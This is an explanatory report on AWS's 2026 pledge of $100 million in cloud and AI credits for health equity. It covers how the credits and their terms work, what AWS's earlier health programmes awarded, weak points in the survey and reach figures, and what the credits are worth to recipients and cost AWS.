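# The AWS Pledge of $100 Million in Cloud and AI Credits for Health Equity

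## What AWS pledged and how cloud credits work

The AWS Health Impact Initiative is a giving programme of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the branch of Amazon that rents out computing over the internet. AWS launched it on 9 November 2026, promising $100 million over five years to organizations that try to improve health in poorly served communities worldwide. The gift comes as credits that reduce a customer's AWS bill, not as cash. The programme follows the Health Equity Initiative, which AWS says fulfilled a $60 million pledge between 2021 and July 2024. The new programme is too recent to have results.

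The credits are intended for health nonprofits, governments and research groups, according to Hughes (2026), in *AWS pledges $100M in cloud, AI credits to close health equity gaps*. Companies can apply too. Robinson (2026), in *AWS Health Impact Initiative*, includes industry organizations and technology firms, and Pennic (2026), in *AWS Launches $100M Health Impact Initiative to Scale Agentic and Cloud Tech*, also mentions hospital systems. A commercial start-up with a product for rural clinics could compete for credits with a charity or a health ministry. Spread evenly, the pledge comes to $20 million a year across all recipients, the same as the Health Equity Initiative averaged over its three years, and the total is larger because the new programme runs longer.

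### Cloud computing, AI services and health equity gaps

Cloud computing means renting computers instead of owning them. Instead of buying servers and paying staff to maintain them, a hospital can run its software on machines in a supplier's data centre and pay each month for the computing time and storage it has used. AWS says it offers more than 200 services, from computing, storage and databases to machine learning and AI.

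AWS lists AI services in the same catalogue and charges for them in much the same way. It named several of these services when it announced an earlier $50 million programme for public bodies. Amazon Bedrock lets a customer's software send questions to large AI models and receive answers. Amazon SageMaker lets customers train models on their own data, and AWS HealthScribe drafts clinical notes from a conversation between doctor and patient.

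Agentic services are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. An ordinary prediction model might give a clinic a list of patients who will probably miss their appointments. An agent would phone those patients, offer another time and enter the new booking. Pennic lists several uses for the initiative, including automated outreach to patients, sorting incoming calls at call centres, and "ambient" tools that work in the background of a consultation to relieve clinical staff. The list also includes predictive analytics, which doesn't require an agent, so the term is used more loosely than its definition suggests. The difference matters to patients because a nurse can overrule a poor prediction before anyone acts on it, whereas an agent that misjudges a call may already have told the caller to wait.

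A health equity gap is an avoidable difference in health or care between groups, for example by income, place, sex or ethnicity. Women's health is one of AWS's examples. Women outlive men in most countries but live with more disability, as AWS's *Building a healthier future for women* points out, and they pay $15.4 billion more out of pocket for care even after accounting for maternity costs. Some differences between the sexes are biological, and a difference counts as an equity gap only to the extent that better care, research or funding could remove it.

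### The three areas

AWS says on its *Our Impact* page that the initiative supports access to quality health services, women's and children's health, and "healthy food for all".

Access to health services is by far the broadest area. Robinson's description covers community services, outpatient care, hospitals, diagnostic testing and medical research, as well as health infrastructure in rural and remote places, in low- and middle-income countries, and in communities that a disease hits especially hard. It is hard to think of a health project for an underserved group that would fall outside it. Applicants therefore have little guidance on what AWS wants most, and outside observers have little basis for holding AWS to account.

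The women's and children's area is narrower and leans towards research. Robinson reports that AWS justifies it with two figures: only 5% of health research funding addresses women's health, and up to half of the medicines given to children lack clinical validation in children. The second is a direct problem, since doctors who prescribe these medicines have to work out the dose from studies of adults. The funding share is harder to interpret because much research on cancer or heart disease concerns both sexes. An equal split would therefore not put women's health at 50%, and the size of the shortfall cannot be judged from the 5% alone. Projects in this area should make research more inclusive, improve health datasets, and fill gaps in knowledge of genetic risks in children and genetic risks that differ by sex. Better data could lead to better treatment, but only after years of further research,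 many of them outside a five-year programme.

Food is the area that sources name least consistently. Hughes writes of food insecurity, meaning that people cannot reliably get enough to eat, while Pennic writes of nutrition, which also covers people who get enough food but eat the wrong things. An earlier AWS credit scheme, Cloud to Table, suggests that the company may define the area broadly. It offered credits to nonprofit and for-profit organizations working anywhere in the food system, from production to waste management. Software that helps a food bank match deliveries to demand affects people's diets much more directly than software that cuts waste at a processing plant, where a health benefit would be harder to detect.

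### How a credit works, from application to bill

Organizations apply either through their AWS account team, the staff AWS assigns to a customer, or through a public portal. The account team route suits existing customers. Columbia University, a longtime customer, first learned of the company's social impact credits from its account team, according to an AWS article on the university's research. A small clinic network without such a contact has to find the portal itself. It is unclear whether applicants do better by one route than the other, which matters because the programme is meant to reach organizations that the market underserves.

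Hughes reports that AWS then sizes the award to the applicant's estimated need and gives the recipient up to two years to use it. Somebody must therefore forecast how much computing, storage and AI the project will consume over that time, which is guesswork for a tool that nobody has used yet. Usage is even harder to predict for agentic services, because one phone conversation with a patient can involve many requests to an AI model, each charged separately.

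AWS's promotional credit terms, last revised on 16 December 2024, set the general rules for all of its promotional credit, the type it has used in its other social impact programmes. The recipient needs an AWS account, and a new account requires a valid credit card. Either the recipient redeems a code, which works only once and on one account, or AWS adds the credit to the account directly. AWS then subtracts the credit from the charges for eligible services on each bill until the credit runs out or expires.

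AWS decides which services are eligible. Unless it makes an exception, credits do not pay for:

- software that other firms sell through AWS Marketplace
- AWS's consultants, known as Professional Services, or its Managed Services, in which AWS staff run a customer's systems
- AWS training and certification
- the more expensive support plans
- the registration of internet domain names
- up-front fees for Savings Plans and Reserved Instances, which are commitments that customers make in advance in return for lower prices.

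Credits also do not cover sales taxes, so a recipient with a large unspent balance can still owe money at the end of the month.

Credits have no cash value. A recipient may not sell, rent or transfer them, but may share them among linked accounts within its own organization. Any unused balance expires without a refund, and AWS may cancel any credit at any time. The two-year term is twice as long as that of credits from AWS's regular programmes for nonprofits and academic research.

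Once the credits run out, AWS bills the recipient for any further usage, which makes the forecast important. Suppose a charity receives $60,000 in credits for 24 months.

| Eligible use per month | Credit used | Credit lost at expiry | Charity's own payments over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $36,000 | $24,000 | $0 |
| $2,500 | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $4,000 | $60,000, gone after 15 months | $0 | $36,000 |

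With low use, two-fifths of the announced gift goes unused. With high use, perhaps because the tool proves popular, the charity has to pay $4,000 a month from the sixteenth month on. In every case, a charity that keeps the tool running without a further award pays the whole bill from the twenty-fifth month. The total of credits awarded therefore overstates the services that recipients use, and the difference can be calculated only from the billing records.

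Governments are among the eligible recipients. Under the terms, a contractor that uses credits on a project for a public body must disclose the credits and their amount to that body in writing and pass on their full value as a discount. It must also make sure that the credits do not influence any advice it gives on choosing cloud services.

### AWS's reasons

Rowland Illing, AWS's chief medical officer, made the case for the programme in a LinkedIn post that Robinson quotes. "AI can do a lot, but it doesn't reach everyone on its own," he wrote, and the organizations closest to underserved communities need help getting access to it and building with it. In the official announcement, he said that agents are transforming health services but too often miss the communities with the greatest need unless organizations know how to obtain and deploy them. AWS adds that organizations without the necessary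 infrastructure and expertise risk falling behind the rest of health care.

This reasoning combines two claims, that AI improves care and that a lack of access and skill keeps local organizations from using it. Robinson also cites a World Economic Forum projection that generative AI will grow faster in health care than in any other industry and reach a value of $491 billion by 2032. This market forecast supports neither claim, because hospitals can buy a great deal of software without their patients becoming any healthier, and fast growth in rich health systems does not explain why a rural clinic lacks access to AI.

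Credits address only part of the obstacle Illing describes. They pay for machines and models, but the know-how he speaks of comes from people, and credits do not normally cover AWS's consultants or paid training. AWS does run free online courses, and on its *Our Impact* page it describes combining credits with technical guidance for social enterprises in general. It has gone much further for its business customers. In August 2026, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported that AWS would invest $1 billion, ten times the health pledge, in a team that places thousands of AI specialists inside customers' organizations to help them move from experiments to everyday use. AWS presumably believes that access to the technology is not enough even for these paying customers, and a community clinic is likely to have fewer technical staff than a bank.

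AWS also has a commercial reason to give credits. In its credit terms, it describes promotional credit as "an incentive to use our Services". The credits can help AWS's sales and still do good. But AWS adapted them from a marketing tool, which explains why the rules cover billing at length and hardly mention health.

### The first participants

AWS's example of a customer in the programme is Eve's Ark, which, according to Robinson, has used AWS to preserve more than one petabyte (a million gigabytes) of women's health research data. That figure appeared on the day the programme launched, so Eve's Ark must have stored most or all of the data beforehand. The archive therefore shows what AWS's storage can do, but it cannot count as a result of the $100 million. Its costs will also continue after the award ends, because AWS charges for storage every month.

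Whitehead (2026), in *AWS Commits $100m in Cloud and AI Credits to Health Projects*, reported the day after the launch that Kenyan health providers are also taking part. The article is tagged "TibERbu Healthnet", which matches the name of tibERbu, a system that Kenya's health ministry and Konza Technopolis, a government technology hub, developed to unify patient records across public hospitals. According to CIO Africa's *Kenya Launches Medical Records Unification System*, it is meant to let doctors and nurses find a patient's digital records in one place during a visit, which should save time and improve diagnosis. Shared records and a research archive both depend mainly on storage and databases, rather than on the agents that dominate the announcement. However, an agent that books visits or follows up with patients would need such records.

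### Terms that remain open

AWS has published the pledge's total, its duration, the three areas it covers, the ways to apply and the time limit on credits. Its *Our Impact* page does not give selection criteria, a maximum award or a split of the money between the areas. AWS's other programmes offer some guidance on what the missing terms might be, but AWS does not have to use the same terms here.

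AWS may well keep selection at its own discretion. For its $50 million programme for public bodies, it wrote that it would decide on credits based on "a variety of factors" and presented its list of them as incomplete, which left it free to weigh others. The criteria matter because the health equity initiative is meant to serve underserved communities but also, according to Robinson, to move projects from prototype to production and large scale, and these aims can conflict. An established organization in a capital city will often look like the safer choice for scale, while the weakest applicants may serve the people with the largest health equity gaps.

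The size of awards will determine how many organizations benefit. In its Education Equity Initiative, which also carries a $100 million pledge, AWS caps each award at $100,000 for 12 months of use and reviews applications every quarter. With the same cap, the health pledge would fund at least 1,000 awards. At $1 million each, it would fund 100. Applicants may also have to contribute resources. Under the Health Equity Initiative, private-sector applicants had to contribute at least 25% of the sum they requested, in cash or in kind, according to ICTworks, a website on technology in international development. Such a rule screens out applicants with no money as well as those with no stake in their own project.

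AWS has not published how it will divide the credits between the areas, so it could give them all to projects on access to care and none to projects on food. It could also divide them in any way between rich and poor countries, or between companies and charities. Each of these choices would change what the programme can do for health equity, but any of them would meet the $100 million pledge.

The general credit terms contain a few reporting duties. If a recipient and AWS agree on milestones for a project, the credits depend on AWS confirming that the recipient has met them. AWS may also ask for details of progress. The terms do not require recipients to measure health outcomes or publish anything, though a separate project agreement could. Recipients must keep confidential whatever they learn about AWS's services by using them, including any security problems, and they need AWS's written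 consent before making a public statement about the credits. A nonprofit that received credits can still publish a trial of its own tool, but it would need AWS's permission to publish an account of how the credits worked out, including any that expired unused.

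## What AWS's earlier health programme delivered: company records and a survey of recipients

AWS has given credits to health organizations since 2020. That record is the closest guide to what the Health Impact Initiative may achieve until the initiative has results. Most of the figures come from AWS and Amazon. They are detailed enough to calculate how quickly AWS awards credits and how large a typical award is, but they contain little evidence on whether anyone's health improved.

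### The diagnostics programme of 2020

In March 2020, AWS launched the Diagnostic Development Initiative to help researchers and companies develop better tests for COVID-19. It promised "an initial investment of $20 million", according to Amazon's *AWS launches global initiative to accelerate COVID-19 diagnostics research and testing*. SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches next phase of COVID-19 diagnostic tools with $20M, expanded scope* (2021) reported that AWS had awarded $8 million to 87 organizations in 17 countries by April 2021. The average award was about $92,000, and the projects included antibody tests, medical imaging, wearable devices and AI tools for detecting the virus. AWS had awarded only 40% of the pledge in the first 13 months, when the need for new tests was probably greatest.

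AWS then extended the programme to cover early outbreak detection, the likely course of the disease and viral genome sequencing. SiliconANGLE describes this phase as having $20 million of new funding, but according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Amazon Web Services launches next phase of $20M COVID-19 diagnostic development project*, AWS planned to use the $12 million left from the original $20 million. Becker's is more likely to be right, because it drew on AWS's own blog post and its figure matches the $8 million already awarded.

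It is unclear what happened to the $12 million. When AWS announced its next health programme later in 2021, it still said it had supported 87 organizations. In September 2022 it added diagnostics as an area of that newer programme. It did not publish a final total for the diagnostics programme on either occasion, or the number of projects that had produced a test doctors could use.

### How the Health Equity Initiative reached $60 million

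The newer programme was the Health Equity Initiative. AWS committed $40 million in credits and technical expertise over three years, according to its *New global program to help customers develop solutions to improve health outcomes*. It invited projects on access to care, on health data that leave out some groups, and on the social determinants of health, meaning living conditions such as housing, transport and food. In a statement GeekWire quoted, Max Peterson, then AWS's vice president for the public sector, called technology "not a silver bullet" for health inequity, though he thought it could speed up research and make access to care more equal.

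In the first year AWS awarded $14 million to nearly 90 organizations, from start-ups and nonprofits to large enterprises, according to AIwire's *AWS Announces Health Equity Initiative Hits One-Year Milestone, Distributes $14M* (2022). Amazon's sustainability summary for 2023 reported another $16.8 million for 125 organizations that year, bringing the total to more than $32 million for 229 organizations. In January 2024 AWS added $20 million to the pledge and also began to favour projects on the health effects of climate change. It completed the programme in July 2024 with 403 recipients.

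Subtracting each published total from the next shows how the pace changed, provided that Amazon counted each organization only once.

| Period | Credits awarded | New recipients | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | about $15.2 million | 104 | $146,000 |
| 2023 | $16.8 million | 125 | $134,000 |
| January–July 2024 | about $28 million | 174 | $161,000 |
| Whole programme | $60 million | 403 | $149,000 |

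AWS awarded almost half of the money in the last seven months. The monthly rate rose from $1.4 million in 2023 to about $4 million in 2024, so AWS can evidently find recipients quickly when it wants to. Its announcements don't say how many applications it received, so it is hard to tell whether it attracted more good applications in 2024 or accepted weaker ones.

On its page for the closed programme, AWS now writes that in 2021 it "pledged to donate $60 million over three years", but the 2021 announcement and GeekWire's report at the time both give $40 million. The true history is more flattering to AWS, which raised its pledge by half and still finished within three years. But the change affects how the new pledge looks. The Health Impact Initiative's $20 million a year is a 50% increase on the original promise of about $13 million a year, but no increase on what AWS eventually awarded.

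There was also a long gap between the two programmes. After July 2024, AWS stopped taking applications for the Health Equity Initiative and referred organizations to its other schemes, such as the Imagine Grant and AWS Activate. It made at least one smaller health commitment during the gap, at its re:Invent conference in late 2024, when it promised up to $2 million in credits to four projects in a women's health programme run by the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a US government agency. If the gap is included, the two commitments come to about $12 million a year between the launches of 2021 and 2026. A programme that does award $20 million every year until 2031 would be steadier. This matters to recipients because a charity whose credits ran out in 2025 could not have asked the Health Equity Initiative for more.

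Sources differ on the number of countries in the Health Equity Initiative. Amazon's *Communities* page gives 39, up from the 28 that AWS reported in January 2024, whereas Pennic gives 80. Pennic also gives 80 for all of AWS's health programmes together, which have supported more than 600 organizations, and the figure probably refers to that larger group. The Health Equity Initiative had 403 recipients and the diagnostics programme had 87, a total of 490, so at least 110 of the organizations must have received other awards.

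AWS replaced "Equity" with "Impact" in the new programme's name. It gives no reason for the change on its *Our Impact* page, where it still says the programme is for underserved populations. It has kept "Equity" in the name of its education programme.

### How many awards the new pledge could fund

The average award under the Health Equity Initiative was about $149,000. If awards stay that size, $100 million will pay for about 670 of them, or 134 a year, the same rate as before.

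The old programme capped each request at $250,000, according to *Apply Now* (Vota, 2024). The average recipient therefore got about 60% of the maximum. Awards could well be larger this time, because AI agents can use a lot of computing. If the average rose to the old cap, the pledge would fund 400 awards in five years, about as many as the Health Equity Initiative made in three. Larger awards are not necessarily worse, since a project with too little credit may stall before it helps anyone. But comparing the two programmes by dollars alone would hide a fall in the number of organizations helped each year.

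### Whether "distributed" means awarded or used

Amazon often writes that it has "distributed" credits, which could mean that AWS has promised them to recipients or that recipients have spent them. Amazon's sustainability summary for 2024 uses the word interchangeably with "awarded", listing a goal to "distribute up to $60 million" in credits next to a reported $60 million "awarded" to 403 customers. AIwire's article on the first year does the same, with "distributes" in the headline and "awarded" in the text.

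The $60 million total almost certainly counts credits awarded rather than credits used, and the dates are further evidence of this. The application round that Vota advertised closed on 30 June 2024, and AWS declared the pledge fulfilled in July. Winners in that round can have used very little of their credits by then, and winners from the round that closed on 31 March had had only a few months. If the total counted credits used, the 174 organizations that joined in 2024 would have had to run up bills averaging $161,000 almost immediately.

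How much of the $60 million recipients used is unknown. If they left a fifth unspent, for example, they received services with a list price of $48 million. AWS could find the actual figure in its billing records. If the old awards lasted no longer than the two years AWS now allows, recipients had used or lost nearly all their credits by the time the new programme opened in November 2026, and AWS could have published the final amount used with the new pledge.

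The same ambiguity will affect the Health Impact Initiative. AWS could award the last of the $100 million in November 2031 and declare the pledge fulfilled, while recipients still had until late 2033 to use their credits. An evaluation in 2031 would therefore be too early to assess the last projects.

The 2021 and 2024 pledges also covered technical expertise, but Amazon counts the entire $60 million as credits in its reports. Either AWS provided the expertise in addition to that sum, or its wording was imprecise.

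### The education pledge as a comparison

AWS's Education Equity Initiative, launched in 2024, is the closest current parallel. AWS describes it as a commitment of up to $100 million in credits and technical expertise. The company distributed $17.9 million in cloud and AI technology for education in 2025, according to Amazon's *Communities* page. At that rate, $100 million would last about five and a half years. The figure may include other education schemes, in which case AWS is distributing the pledged support more slowly.

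The Health Equity Initiative awarded $14 million in its first year, so $17.9 million is a respectable start. That amount suggests that AWS can award credits at nearly the pace the health programme needs. However, AWS pledged "up to" $100 million, so it could award less without breaking the pledge.

AWS has published more about how it runs the education programme. Its criteria for judging applications include whether they define measures of impact, set milestones and have a workable plan for sustaining the project. AWS engineers give advice and demonstrations but do not build anything for recipients, so a school or charity still needs its own developers.

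AWS also asks education recipients to share data on their impact periodically, and says it will use the data to contact them about "opportunities for storytelling", meaning joint publicity. Similar reports from health recipients would be useful, but publicity favours successes. A recipient whose tool nobody used is unlikely to be featured, although its experience might help the next applicant most.

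### What recipients reported

AWS's announcements about the Health Equity Initiative contain several such stories. Hyrax Biosciences, a South African company that analyses virus genomes, is the clearest example of a recipient that needed more computing power. Its work involves very large amounts of data, and its chief executive, Simon Travers, told Amazon that AWS allowed it to process raw data in hours instead of days or weeks. With the programme's support, Hyrax was extending its COVID-19 work to HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Faster analysis can help health authorities spot a new variant sooner, although patients benefit only if the authorities then act on it.

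Computing is a smaller part of the problem for Hurone AI, a Seattle start-up. Its Gukiza app lets cancer doctors in Rwanda follow patients by text message. Rwanda has an estimated 10 to 20 oncologists for nearly 13 million people, so an app that saves each oncologist time could be valuable, but the credits cannot be spent on training more oncologists. Hurone's founder, Kingsley Ndoh, said the app increases survival rates. Amazon published the claim without survival figures.

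Other recipients reported growth. FOLX, a US company that provides online care for LGBTQIA+ people, expanded from 26 states to all 50 and increased its subscribers by more than 40%, according to AWS's January 2024 announcement. Its chief technology officer credited the programme with helping it serve more patients. But FOLX launched only in 2020, and young companies with a popular service often grow quickly. The programme's contribution to the subscriber growth can't be determined without knowing how similar companies grew without credits.

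Healthvana came closer to measuring a change in behaviour. The US company sends patients reminders, including to take PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. Patients with its PrEP care plan were twice as likely to return for their first refill as patients not connected to Healthvana. This is promising because PrEP protects only people who keep taking it. But the two groups may have differed from the start, because patients who sign up for reminders may be more determined to take their medicine, and clinics that buy such a service may be better organized. Jacaranda Health, which runs a text-message service for mothers in sub-Saharan Africa, also reported better use of care.

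AWS chose these examples from several hundred recipients, so they show that some organizations put credits to serious use, but not how often this happened.

### The survey of 83 recipients

Pennic reports on an "independent evaluation" of 83 past recipients of the Health Equity Initiative, 60% of whom named the cost of cloud hosting and computing as the largest barrier to modernizing technology in the regions where they work. They also ranked AWS credits as their most pressing operational need. Robinson reports that 92% of recipients worked on access to health services or on their quality, and that 53% used AI or machine learning. Robinson gives these figures for recipients in general, so they could come from the same evaluation or from AWS's records on all 403 recipients.

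The 83 organizations make up about a fifth of all recipients, and nothing in Pennic's account suggests that the evaluator chose them at random. Organizations whose projects went well are usually easier to find and more willing to answer than those that gave up or closed. If the sample had been random, the 60% who named cost would have a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. Cost would still be the most common answer, since no more than about half could have named any other barrier.

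A larger problem is that every organization in the survey had applied for credits. An organization that already owned servers, or that had no staff to build software, had little reason to apply, so the survey was bound to find many organizations that worried about computing costs. Recipients may also have hoped for another award, which gave them a reason to rank credits highly. Their answers are good evidence that they valued what they received, but poor evidence of what holds back health organizations in general.

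The evaluation, as Pennic describes it, also had no comparison group. Rejected applicants would have been a natural choice, since they too had health projects and wanted credits. If most of them built their tools anyway, the credits made less difference than recipients' gratitude suggests.

### The 109 million people reached

On its page for the closed programme, AWS says recipients' tools had reached 109 million people by June 2024, the largest claim anyone has made for the programme. AWS attributes the figure to "an external survey from Deloitte", the accounting and consulting firm.

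Deloitte may also have carried out the evaluation of 83 recipients, since that evaluation and Deloitte's survey were both outside studies of the same programme, and AWS would have had little reason to commission two. This is unproven because Pennic does not name the evaluator and AWS does not say how many organizations Deloitte surveyed. AWS also does not say who paid Deloitte, but AWS is the most likely client because the survey concerned its own recipients.

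If the two studies are the same, the figure of 109 million is based on answers from 83 organizations. Either those organizations reached an average of 1.3 million people each, or Deloitte used their answers to estimate a total for all recipients. Such an estimate would be unreliable, because one or two very large organizations in the sample could add tens of millions of people to it.

Even spread over all 403 recipients, 109 million people comes to an average of about 270,000 each. FOLX, which AWS presented as a success, had tens of thousands of patients, and Healthvana had more than 500,000. A few very large recipients probably account for much of the total. They might, for instance, supply software to national health systems, where one contract can cover millions of people.

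AWS has not explained how Deloitte counted reach, and the method could change the figure greatly. A person who received one text message might count the same as a patient whose doctor used the tool for a year. People who used the tool before the award might count too, although the credits did not help reach them. Someone served by two recipients could be counted twice. If recipients estimated their own numbers, they had an incentive to overestimate.

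On its *Our Impact* page, AWS now describes the same 109 million as "lives impacted via AWS health initiative investments since 2021". That phrase suggests more than reaching people, but AWS offers no new measurement to support it. The number has not changed since June 2024, even though it now describes all of AWS's health investments rather than one programme. Either AWS has not updated the count, or it has applied an old figure to a broader category.

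Dividing $60 million by 109 million people gives 55 cents each, or less if recipients left credits unused. A low cost per person is not in itself a reason for doubt, since an appointment reminder costs very little to send and can still be useful. But the 55 cents is only AWS's share. Other funders paid for the nurses who answered questions, the clinics that received the patients and the staff who wrote the software. Any health gains came from all of this spending together, and they may have been large for some people and zero for many others. The 109 million is at best a measure of reach, and it cannot be used to calculate the credits' effect on health.

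### Whether cost is the main barrier

The finding on costs matters for the new programme because credits mainly lower the price of computing. If that price really is the main obstacle for 60% of health organizations, $100 million in credits is a suitable form of help. But if most of them lack staff, skills or usable data, many will struggle to spend what they receive.

AWS concluded from another of its surveys that many people working in health care face a different obstacle, gaps in their AI skills, even though they recognize how important the technology is. The article reporting this conclusion also promoted AWS's training courses. AWS therefore offers something to address the obstacle identified in each survey, credits in one case and courses in the other. Both obstacles may be real, but neither survey can establish which is larger.

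The recipients' projects involve other shortages. Hurone AI works in a country with very few oncologists and hopes to make up for the lack of cancer data from African patients. The National Health IT Collaborative for the Underserved, one of the customers AWS named when it launched the Health Equity Initiative, was trying to combine data held by different levels of government. An organization can use credits to store and analyse such data once it has them, but it would still need to persuade agencies to share their records and find other funding to collect new ones.

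The earlier survey answers may also not fully apply to the new programme. Only about half of the earlier recipients used AI or machine learning, so many complaints about hosting costs were presumably about ordinary websites, databases and apps. An agent that phones patients also needs a connection to the clinic's booking system and somebody to deal with the calls it handles badly, so a clinic could have enough credit for the computing and still be unable to start.

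A fairer test would be an independent survey of clinics and charities that have never applied to a cloud company. It would need to ask separately about money for computing and money for staff, because "cost" can mean either. Credits can cover a $2,000 monthly cloud bill for up to two years, but they can't pay a software engineer's salary.

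## What the credits are worth to AWS and to recipients: economics and accounts

Recipients cannot pay salaries with AWS credits, but the credits can free money for salaries by covering AWS bills that recipients would otherwise have paid themselves. Credits of $100,000 can be worth the full amount to a charity that would have spent that much on AWS anyway, but almost nothing to one that would have spent very little. The cost to AWS of providing them is different from either amount.

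### When a credit is as good as cash

Economists who compare in-kind gifts with cash start by asking what the recipient would have bought anyway. A family that spends $400 a month on food and receives $100 in food vouchers can use them for its normal shopping and spend the $100 it saves on rent, so the vouchers are as good as cash. If the family received $500 in vouchers, it would have to spend the last $100 on extra food, which it might value at much less than $100.

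Cloud credits work the same way. Suppose a clinic network plans to spend $60,000 a year on AWS and receives $150,000 in credits, about the average award under the Health Equity Initiative, valid for two years. The first $120,000 replaces bills the network would have paid, which frees that much cash for other uses. The other $30,000 must go on extra computing or lapse. If that computing is as useful to the network as $10,000 in cash, the award is worth $130,000 to it.

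In general, an award of C dollars to an organization that planned to spend P dollars on eligible services during the term is worth

min(C, P) + v

where min(C, P) is the smaller of the two sums and v is the value to the recipient of any extra computing, somewhere between zero and its price. For the same $150,000 award, the result varies widely with the recipient's plans.

| Planned AWS spending per year | Cash freed over two years | Credit left for extra computing | Worth to the recipient |
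|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $150,000 | $0 to $150,000 |
| $20,000 | $40,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 to $150,000 |
| $60,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 to $150,000 |
| $75,000 or more | $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 |

Credits are therefore most like cash for established AWS customers and least like it for the small clinics without cloud services that AWS says it wants to help. But credits that only replace planned spending don't give anyone more computing. If the purpose is to get AI to organizations that lack it, the award helps only to the extent that it pays for computing recipients wouldn't otherwise have bought.

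The calculation also assumes that the recipient can keep what it saves. If a foundation's grant was paying the cloud bill, the foundation may want the unspent money back. A health ministry may cut a clinic's computing budget once AWS covers the bill. Some of the help may also have been available already. Eligible nonprofits can get $5,000 in AWS credits every year through TechSoup, which supplies technology to charities. A charity that would have to give up those credits gains $10,000 less from a two-year award.

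### Staff, phones, training and supervision

Suppose the clinic network uses its extra $30,000 in credits to run an agent that calls patients who have missed appointments. It also needs an engineer, phones for its outreach workers, training for receptionists, and a nurse to check the agent's advice. If all this costs $90,000 over two years, the network can pay for it from the $120,000 it has saved on its AWS bill.

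A clinic that has never used AWS saves nothing and has to find the $90,000 elsewhere. Until it does, its $150,000 in credits may be worthless to it. Credits from AWS's regular nonprofit programme would not solve the problem, because they have much the same exclusions, according to Connecting Up's *What is the AWS Credits Program for Nonprofits*.

### Awards sized to need, and research on in-kind gifts

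AWS can reply that it bases awards on each recipient's estimated needs, as Hughes reports, so there should be little surplus. Similarly, AWS asks applicants to its education programme to price 12 months of their project with its online calculator. They must also confirm that they have people who can build on its cloud. The same requirement in the health programme would prevent much waste, though it would also exclude some of the organizations with the fewest resources.

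However, an estimate of need can include computing that the recipient never planned to buy. A clinic may need $150,000 of computing for a project that it would never have started without the award. The credits then match the project's needs but free no cash. Their value to the clinic is the project's value minus its other costs.

In the evaluation that Pennic describes, past recipients gave credits a high priority. This fits the theory, since organizations with large hosting bills can treat credits almost as cash, but it does not show that they would choose credits over money. A better question would have been how much cash they would accept in place of $100,000 in credits.

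Most research on cash and in-kind gifts is about households rather than organizations. In *Microenterprise Growth and the Flypaper Effect*, Fafchamps, McKenzie, Quinn and Woodruff (2014) randomly gave some owners of very small businesses in Ghana cash and others goods for the business. Among women, only the goods raised profits. The difference was less certain among men. The researchers linked the difference more to self-control than to pressure from relatives, since cash is easier to spend on daily needs than a sewing machine or a stock of cloth.

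A restricted gift can therefore do more than cash when the recipient would otherwise spend the money on something else. That could happen in a charity too, if urgent expenses always come before a new computer system. But a clinic network has a board and a budget, which should reduce the risk. The businesses in Ghana could also choose goods that suited them, whereas credits can be spent with only one supplier. The experiment is a reason to doubt that cash is always better, but it is weak evidence for cloud credits in particular.

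### What falling AI prices do to a fixed credit

The dollar value of a credit is fixed, but the price of AI is falling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark test has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, if the AI for one automated call to a patient costs 13 cents when an award begins, it would cost one cent after a year and less than a tenth of a cent after two. A recipient that spread its spending evenly over the two years could make about 33 times as many calls as one that spent everything on the first day.

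But lower prices also shrink the bill that the credits replace. If $20,000 of the clinic network's $60,000 annual bill is for AI, and the price drops 13-fold after the first year, the second-year bill falls to about $41,500. The award then frees about $101,500 instead of $120,000, and the surplus grows from $30,000 to $48,500. The network can run far more AI than it expected, but the award saves it less cash.

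Real bills will probably fall less than this. Epoch AI's estimate holds quality constant, and many users prefer to switch to a better model when prices drop. A clinic also has to change models to get the lower price, and it should test the new one before using it with patients. According to Amazon (2026), Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as a year earlier, while all customers together used nearly 17 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text by which suppliers measure AI use.

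Storage and databases are not getting cheaper nearly as fast, so a research archive such as Eve's Ark would gain little. In projects that rely on AI, staff and supervision will make up more of the total cost and computing less. Credits pledged until 2031 could therefore end up paying for the part of these projects that recipients can most easily afford.

### What the gift costs AWS

AWS counts its credits at list price, but providing the services costs it less. In the third quarter of 2026, it had sales of $45.98 billion and operating income of $17.77 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). That is an operating margin of 38.6%, so AWS spent about 61 cents per dollar of sales. At this average, the $100 million pledge would cost it about $61 million if recipients used every credit. A year earlier, when the margin was about 35%, the same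 services would have cost about $65 million.

The $61 million is a rough figure. Many large customers pay less than list price, so a dollar of credits buys services that AWS sells, on average, for less than a dollar. If the average discount were 20%, the pledge would cost about $49 million. The 61 cents also includes advertising and product development, which hardly increase when one more clinic joins, and credits that expire unused cost AWS almost nothing beyond administration. On the other hand, operating income is calculated before the cost of financing new data centres, which is currently considerable.

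An average can also be misleading because the cost of a gift is what AWS gives up to make it. If a server would otherwise stand idle, AWS has already paid for the machine and the building, so lending it to a charity adds little more than the cost of electricity. If customers are waiting for the same server, AWS loses a sale, and the gift costs it close to the list price or the discounted price the next customer would have paid.

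In late 2026, AWS was short of capacity. Bishop (2026) wrote in *Amazon earnings preview* that demand exceeded what AWS could supply, after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said that customers had booked its capacity for 2026 and most of 2027. On a call on 29 October, Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "customers are gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). A Chinese-language account of the same call put AWS's backlog of orders at $578 billion (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*).

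AWS could therefore probably have sold any hour of AI chip time that it gave to a charity in November 2026. The shortage may be milder for ordinary storage and computing, although Jassy told investors that AI use increases demand for those as well. The shortage may also end before the programme does. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026 and considerably more in 2027. Jassy forecast that AWS's sales would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If growth falls short of that, AWS could have many idle machines, and giving credits would cost it very little.

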